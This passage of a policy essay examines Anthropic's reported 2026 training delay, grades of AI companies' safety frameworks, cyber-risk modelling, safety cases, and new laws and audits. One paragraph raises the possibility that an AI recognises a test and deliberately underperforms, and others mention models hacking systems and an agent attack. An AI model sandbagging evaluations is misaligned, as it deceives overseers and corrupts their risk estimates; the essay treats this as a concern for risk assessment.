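Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit on the revenue lost to the delay. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. At that rate, revenue grows by about 19% in six weeks. If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, revenue in a quarter of that size would be about $2.6 billion lower. The true loss is probably smaller, because existing products can keep growing and Anthropic can use the chips for other work in the meantime. It could be larger if customers leave for a rival and do not come back. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's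 revenue in 2025, and that many large clients had no long-term contract.

Anthropic could afford the loss. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before raising another $81 billion from the share sale. But it had also signed agreements worth up to $807 billion for chips, data centres and computing power over the next decade, according to a New York Times tally in The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Some of the agreements are conditional, but Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for the rest.

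Other shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders to end a delay, because the founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders can therefore ignore complaints that would threaten executives at other companies. A lower share price can still make a delay more expensive, because the company gets less money for any new shares it sells. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading but had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement, during a wider fall in AI shares.

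### How much the delay proves

Outsiders never saw the original schedule. Large training projects often run late because chips or data are not ready, and a company could present such a delay as a safety measure. The delay announced in November may also be partly or wholly the one that investors had already read about in the prospectus in October, since six weeks is "more than a month". If it was the same delay, Anthropic presented something it had already disclosed as a new sacrifice. Two separate delays would make the model at least ten weeks late.

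The earlier disclosure also supports the company. The State of AI, a website, points out that talking about existential risk had long been easy for Anthropic and part of its brand, but that it made the statements in its prospectus under legal liability. Investors can sue over false statements there, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the October delay. The liability gives less support to the warnings about catastrophe, because a company preparing to sell shares can get into trouble for omitting a danger but rarely for listing too many, and so has good reason to list every one it can think of.

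The delay also serves more than one purpose. Better security would make it harder for criminals or hostile governments to steal a dangerous model, but it would also protect Anthropic's most valuable property. A company that cared only about profit might accept a delay of several weeks to keep its methods from competitors. Moving staff to alignment and monitoring is better evidence of concern for the public because it does less to protect trade secrets.

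Scripps News reports that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but also that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Delaying pretraining affects products that customers would not have seen for months, so Anthropic could keep earning money from its existing models while it waited, which makes the sacrifice smaller. Pretraining may still be the right place to slow down if the greatest danger comes from the next generation of models.

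In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but says that at other times it has not, or has had little choice. Amodei also rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI can be built safely. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out.

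None of the three commitments in the appendix clearly required the November delay, since rivals were close and Anthropic did not claim that all of them had strong safeguards. Amodei and his colleagues chose to delay, as the high-reliability school would expect of determined leaders. Their decision is also close to the 2023 promise to halt training while safeguards catch up. Under the old policy, though, employees or outsiders could have said that a pause was due and asked why it had not begun. Now they have to rely on the company's judgement about when to start and end a delay. Mint reports that Anthropic may wait beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress. If the company published the specific security and alignment results it wants before then, others could check whether it started training because it had achieved them or because it had run out of time.

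## Risk estimates and outside checks in AI safety frameworks

Anthropic delayed its training in November 2026 because its leaders chose to, and they decide when the delay ends. A safety framework could take part of that choice away from them, but only if it fixed in advance how much risk the company will accept, what the company must do if a model exceeds that level, and who can make it comply. Developers have mostly left these points vague. Researchers have tried to supply the missing risk estimates, and governments have begun to impose their own requirements.

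### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The researchers all work at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each one from 0% to 100%, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

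Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
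| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and her colleagues conclude that most companies could triple their scores by adopting commitments that already exist in the industry, but this may be too hopeful. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are not yet dangerous gives up little by promising to stop if they become so. The grades also cover only the written frameworks, so they don't show whether companies follow them. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's grade is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

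A few criteria are a better guide than the total scores to what would happen under pressure. On a clear commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short, no company scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic was an exception, with an officer whose duties included making sure the policy had enough resources. At OpenAI, the board can reverse management's decisions. But none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report findings without interference.

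### Commitments that weakened

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show certain outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It had also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. Grok 4, which it had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

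NASA similarly loosened its limit for the Shuttle's engines after finding cracked turbine blades. xAI may have had a better reason, since its thresholds were still a draft and may have been too low. But xAI gave outsiders no explanation to judge.

Google DeepMind had set one threshold at an AI that could, for example, double the pace of AI progress compared with 2020–2024. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much more open to interpretation. It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from competitors' models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. If all three companies judge their risks relative to one another, a lapse at one gives the others a reason to relax their own standards.

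Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it dropped its pause pledge, so critics could dispute its specific reasons.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as finding flaws in well-defended software without help. A risk threshold describes how likely a given harm is, like aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, though some also say what harm they want to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But none of the twelve companies said what probability of such harm it would accept.

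A practical reason for this preference is that developers can test a model's abilities before release, whereas the risk also depends on who will use it, what those people want and how well their targets defend themselves. The same model can therefore carry very different risks. Suppose one user in 10 million would attempt a serious attack each year, and the model would let 1% of them succeed.

| Release | Would-be attackers | Expected successful attacks per year |
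|---|---|---|
| 500 million members of the public | 50 | 0.5 |
| The same public, with a filter that stops 90% of attacks | 50 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 users, no better vetted than the public | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

All three releases are on the same side of any capability threshold. With a risk threshold of 0.01 attacks per year, the company could make only the third release. It would also know that its filter had to become at least five times better before a public release.

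This matters most when computing power is short. A capability threshold sets when safeguards are needed but not how good they must be, so managers can use weaker safeguards and still keep their promise. NASA's lists of critical items had a similar weakness because they left out the likelihood of failure.

One advantage of capability thresholds is that a test result is fairly hard to dispute, while a company under pressure to move quickly can revise the many inputs to a risk estimate. A developer could get some of the benefit of both by using risk estimates to set its capability thresholds before it has a finished model to sell.

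### Estimating the risk from AI-assisted hackers

That requires a way to convert a test score into an estimate of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The method resembles PRA, but it models the steps of an attack instead of failing parts. The most fully developed scenario is an attack on a medium-sized company.

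1. Describe the attack. A gang of about ten people, with about $1 million, breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through software that the company has failed to update. The gang steals data, encrypts the company's computers and demands a ransom of about $100,000.
2. Estimate the risk without AI. From police, government and industry reports, the researchers judged that 10 such gangs was the most likely number, with a 90% range of 1 to 40. They also estimated how often each gang attacks, how much damage a successful attack does, and how likely each step is to succeed. They gave the gang a 70% chance of gaining greater control of the system, then a 65% chance of spreading through the network, then an 80% chance of carrying out the encryption. Together these give 36%, before counting the other steps.
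3. Ask experts how AI would change each estimate. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered tasks of increasing difficulty from two standard tests of hacking ability, and estimated what would happen if attackers had an AI that could do each one. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates, with a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence. They discussed their disagreements and then revised their answers.
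4. Simulate the result. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

The calculation in each run is:

Yearly loss = gangs × attacks per gang × P(success) × damage per success

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

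Because the factors multiply, moderate increases in each can greatly increase the total. If 10 gangs each make 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs $500,000, the yearly loss is $5 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the loss rises to about $25 million. A developer that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would find a 50% increase and miss most of the added loss.

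### What the estimates showed

Murray and colleagues compared attackers without AI to attackers using the best models of October 2025, which could solve 55% of the tasks in one test and 12.5% in the other. AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected damage rose further when the researchers assumed the AI could solve every task. The increases came from the number of attacks in some scenarios and from their success or cost in others.

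The estimates were very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, the average loss in the experts' simulation was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a minority of very bad outcomes raised it sharply. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

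There were also too few experts to cover all nine scenarios, so for eight of them the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the results. When they tested this method on the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce risk, part of the reduction occurred because the model gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average.

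Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their work is more useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about. Within a year of October 2025, OpenAI released a model that it rated a Critical cybersecurity risk, so the estimates for the "best" models were already out of date. A developer can put a newer model's test score into the same calculation, but only until its models solve every task in the tests.

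*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a broader method with less exact results. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), assessors work through a list of an AI's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the risk in a band instead of giving a single figure. They must write down their assumptions as they go. The method covers more dangers than nine scenarios can, but a company could find it easier to argue about which band a risk belongs in.

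### Objections particular to AI

PRA works best when analysts can list the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is much harder for an AI that people can use for almost anything and whose mistakes can look like correct answers.

There are also few AI accidents to learn from, which is why SaferAI uses expert judgement, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The 1990 study of the Shuttle's tiles was useful despite the same problem, but its analysts had records of debris damage and knew how the tiles worked. Analysts have records of past ransomware attacks, but they have no baseline for an attack that nobody has attempted, and zero multiplied by any increase is still zero. Murray and colleagues admit that their method does not work for entirely new threats, which include some of the worst threats that developers' frameworks are meant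 to prevent.

Attackers also adapt, unlike pipes and valves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that this can quickly make a model built on past data obsolete. Ignoring adaptation also makes safeguards look better than they are. Suppose an attacker has a 4% chance of success by one route and 3% by another, and can try only one. Blocking the first route appears to remove the 4% risk, but the attacker switches to the second and the risk falls by only one percentage point. Analysts can include such choices in their calculations, although SaferAI's first models left out how defenders might respond.

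The hardest objection is that an AI could recognise a test and deliberately do badly, as some researchers fear, which would make every risk estimate based on its score too low. More experts and more simulations would not correct this. The falsified tests of the Navy's steel caused a similar problem, but another laboratory could have exposed them by retesting the steel. A second laboratory testing an AI might get the same false result unless it could examine the model's internal workings or detect the deception another way.

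These objections are strong reasons not to treat a risk estimate as a measurement, but weaker reasons to make no estimate at all, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it has written that level down.

### Safety cases

Some developers and researchers prefer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot do serious harm, that its safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have referred to safety cases in their frameworks.

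A safety case can combine test results, engineering decisions and expert judgement without reducing them to one number. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer. At Davis-Besse, putting that burden on the operator would have made the lack of evidence count against FirstEnergy instead of the NRC.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. Most proposed AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model. In aerospace, engineers begin the argument while they are designing the system and continue it until they retire it. They base their claim that an aircraft is safe on decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. A case that a developer writes at the end can become "paper safety",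 a document that justifies a decision already made. After *Challenger*, the National Research Council made much the same criticism of NASA's written arguments for keeping critical parts.

Budget pressure makes this more likely. By the time a model is finished, its developer has spent the money and may have announced a release date, so a flaw found then is very expensive. If the developer has to make its safety case before training and update it at set points, it can still change course fairly cheaply.

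Even with a safety case, someone has to decide how safe is safe enough. Someone also has to judge the argument, and if that person works for the chief executive who wants the release, the case may make little difference.

### Duties set by law

Outsiders can make a developer spend money on safety, disclose what it is doing, or get permission before proceeding. Governments have so far relied mainly on disclosure.

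Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare the main rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers of the riskiest models can use it to show that they comply with binding European law. Those that decline must show compliance another way. Under the Code, developers define tiers of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They must report within two days any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

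The Code goes further than disclosure. Developers agree to keep developing or selling a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and their management must oversee whether the people responsible for safety have suitable staff, money and computing power. This gives a regulator grounds to ask about a safety team that lacks computing power. But the Code sets no minimum share of these resources for safety, and each developer decides its own criteria for acceptable risk. Developers must also use "state of the art" methods to model risks, although Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what those methods are.

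California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives those worried about their legal position a reason to promise less, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

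New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

Since 2023, China has required developers of public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment before release and to register their models. The assessment mostly concerns content, discrimination and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require tests for catastrophic risks.

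Courts may also put pressure on developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, developers will have a stronger financial reason to prevent such attacks, though BP's experience suggests that having to pay for accidents is a poor substitute for limits set in advance.

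### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models hacking other systems, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review internal reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He continued to oppose federal legislation, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse.

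At the meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", but Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. An independent board committee might have heard those concerns, but only if staff or auditors could report to it without going through the same executives.

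In November Amodei outlined a federal law that would go beyond the accord. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside each company. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and slow the development of the most capable models. These last two measures would affect whether a company could proceed, and would bind its competitors too.

The table compares these measures as they stood in December 2026.

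| Measure | Spending | Disclosure | Permission to proceed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Suitable resources, with no minimum | Framework and incident reports to the regulator | The developer must judge the risks acceptable | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law |
| California's SB 53 | None required | Public framework, incident reports | Only what the developer's own framework requires | In force |
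| New York's RAISE Act | None required | Public framework, incident reports | Only what the developer's own framework requires | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| China's 2023 measures | None required | Registration | Security assessment before release | In force |
| White House accord | None required | Outside evaluation, reports to a board committee | None required | Signed, with no announced enforcement |
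| Amodei's outline | None stated | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators | Limits on the pace of development | Proposal |

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

A promise about resources is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can see how it uses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI developers in depth, much as accountants examine a company's books. The auditors would interview staff and see records of decisions and how the company divides its computing power. With those records, an auditor could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge without making the figures public.

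Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only this level. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the two highest levels is feasible yet. The scope of an audit also matters. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but the review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had made its models safe.

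An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, could notice such changes as they happen. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised similar access. They could see whether a pause is real and whether a safety team is getting its chips. But access alone would not let them stop a training run the way the Navy's engineers can stop a submarine from going to sea.

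If the developer pays for an audit, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. NASA's safety staff had the same difficulty because they depended on the Shuttle programme for funding. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.
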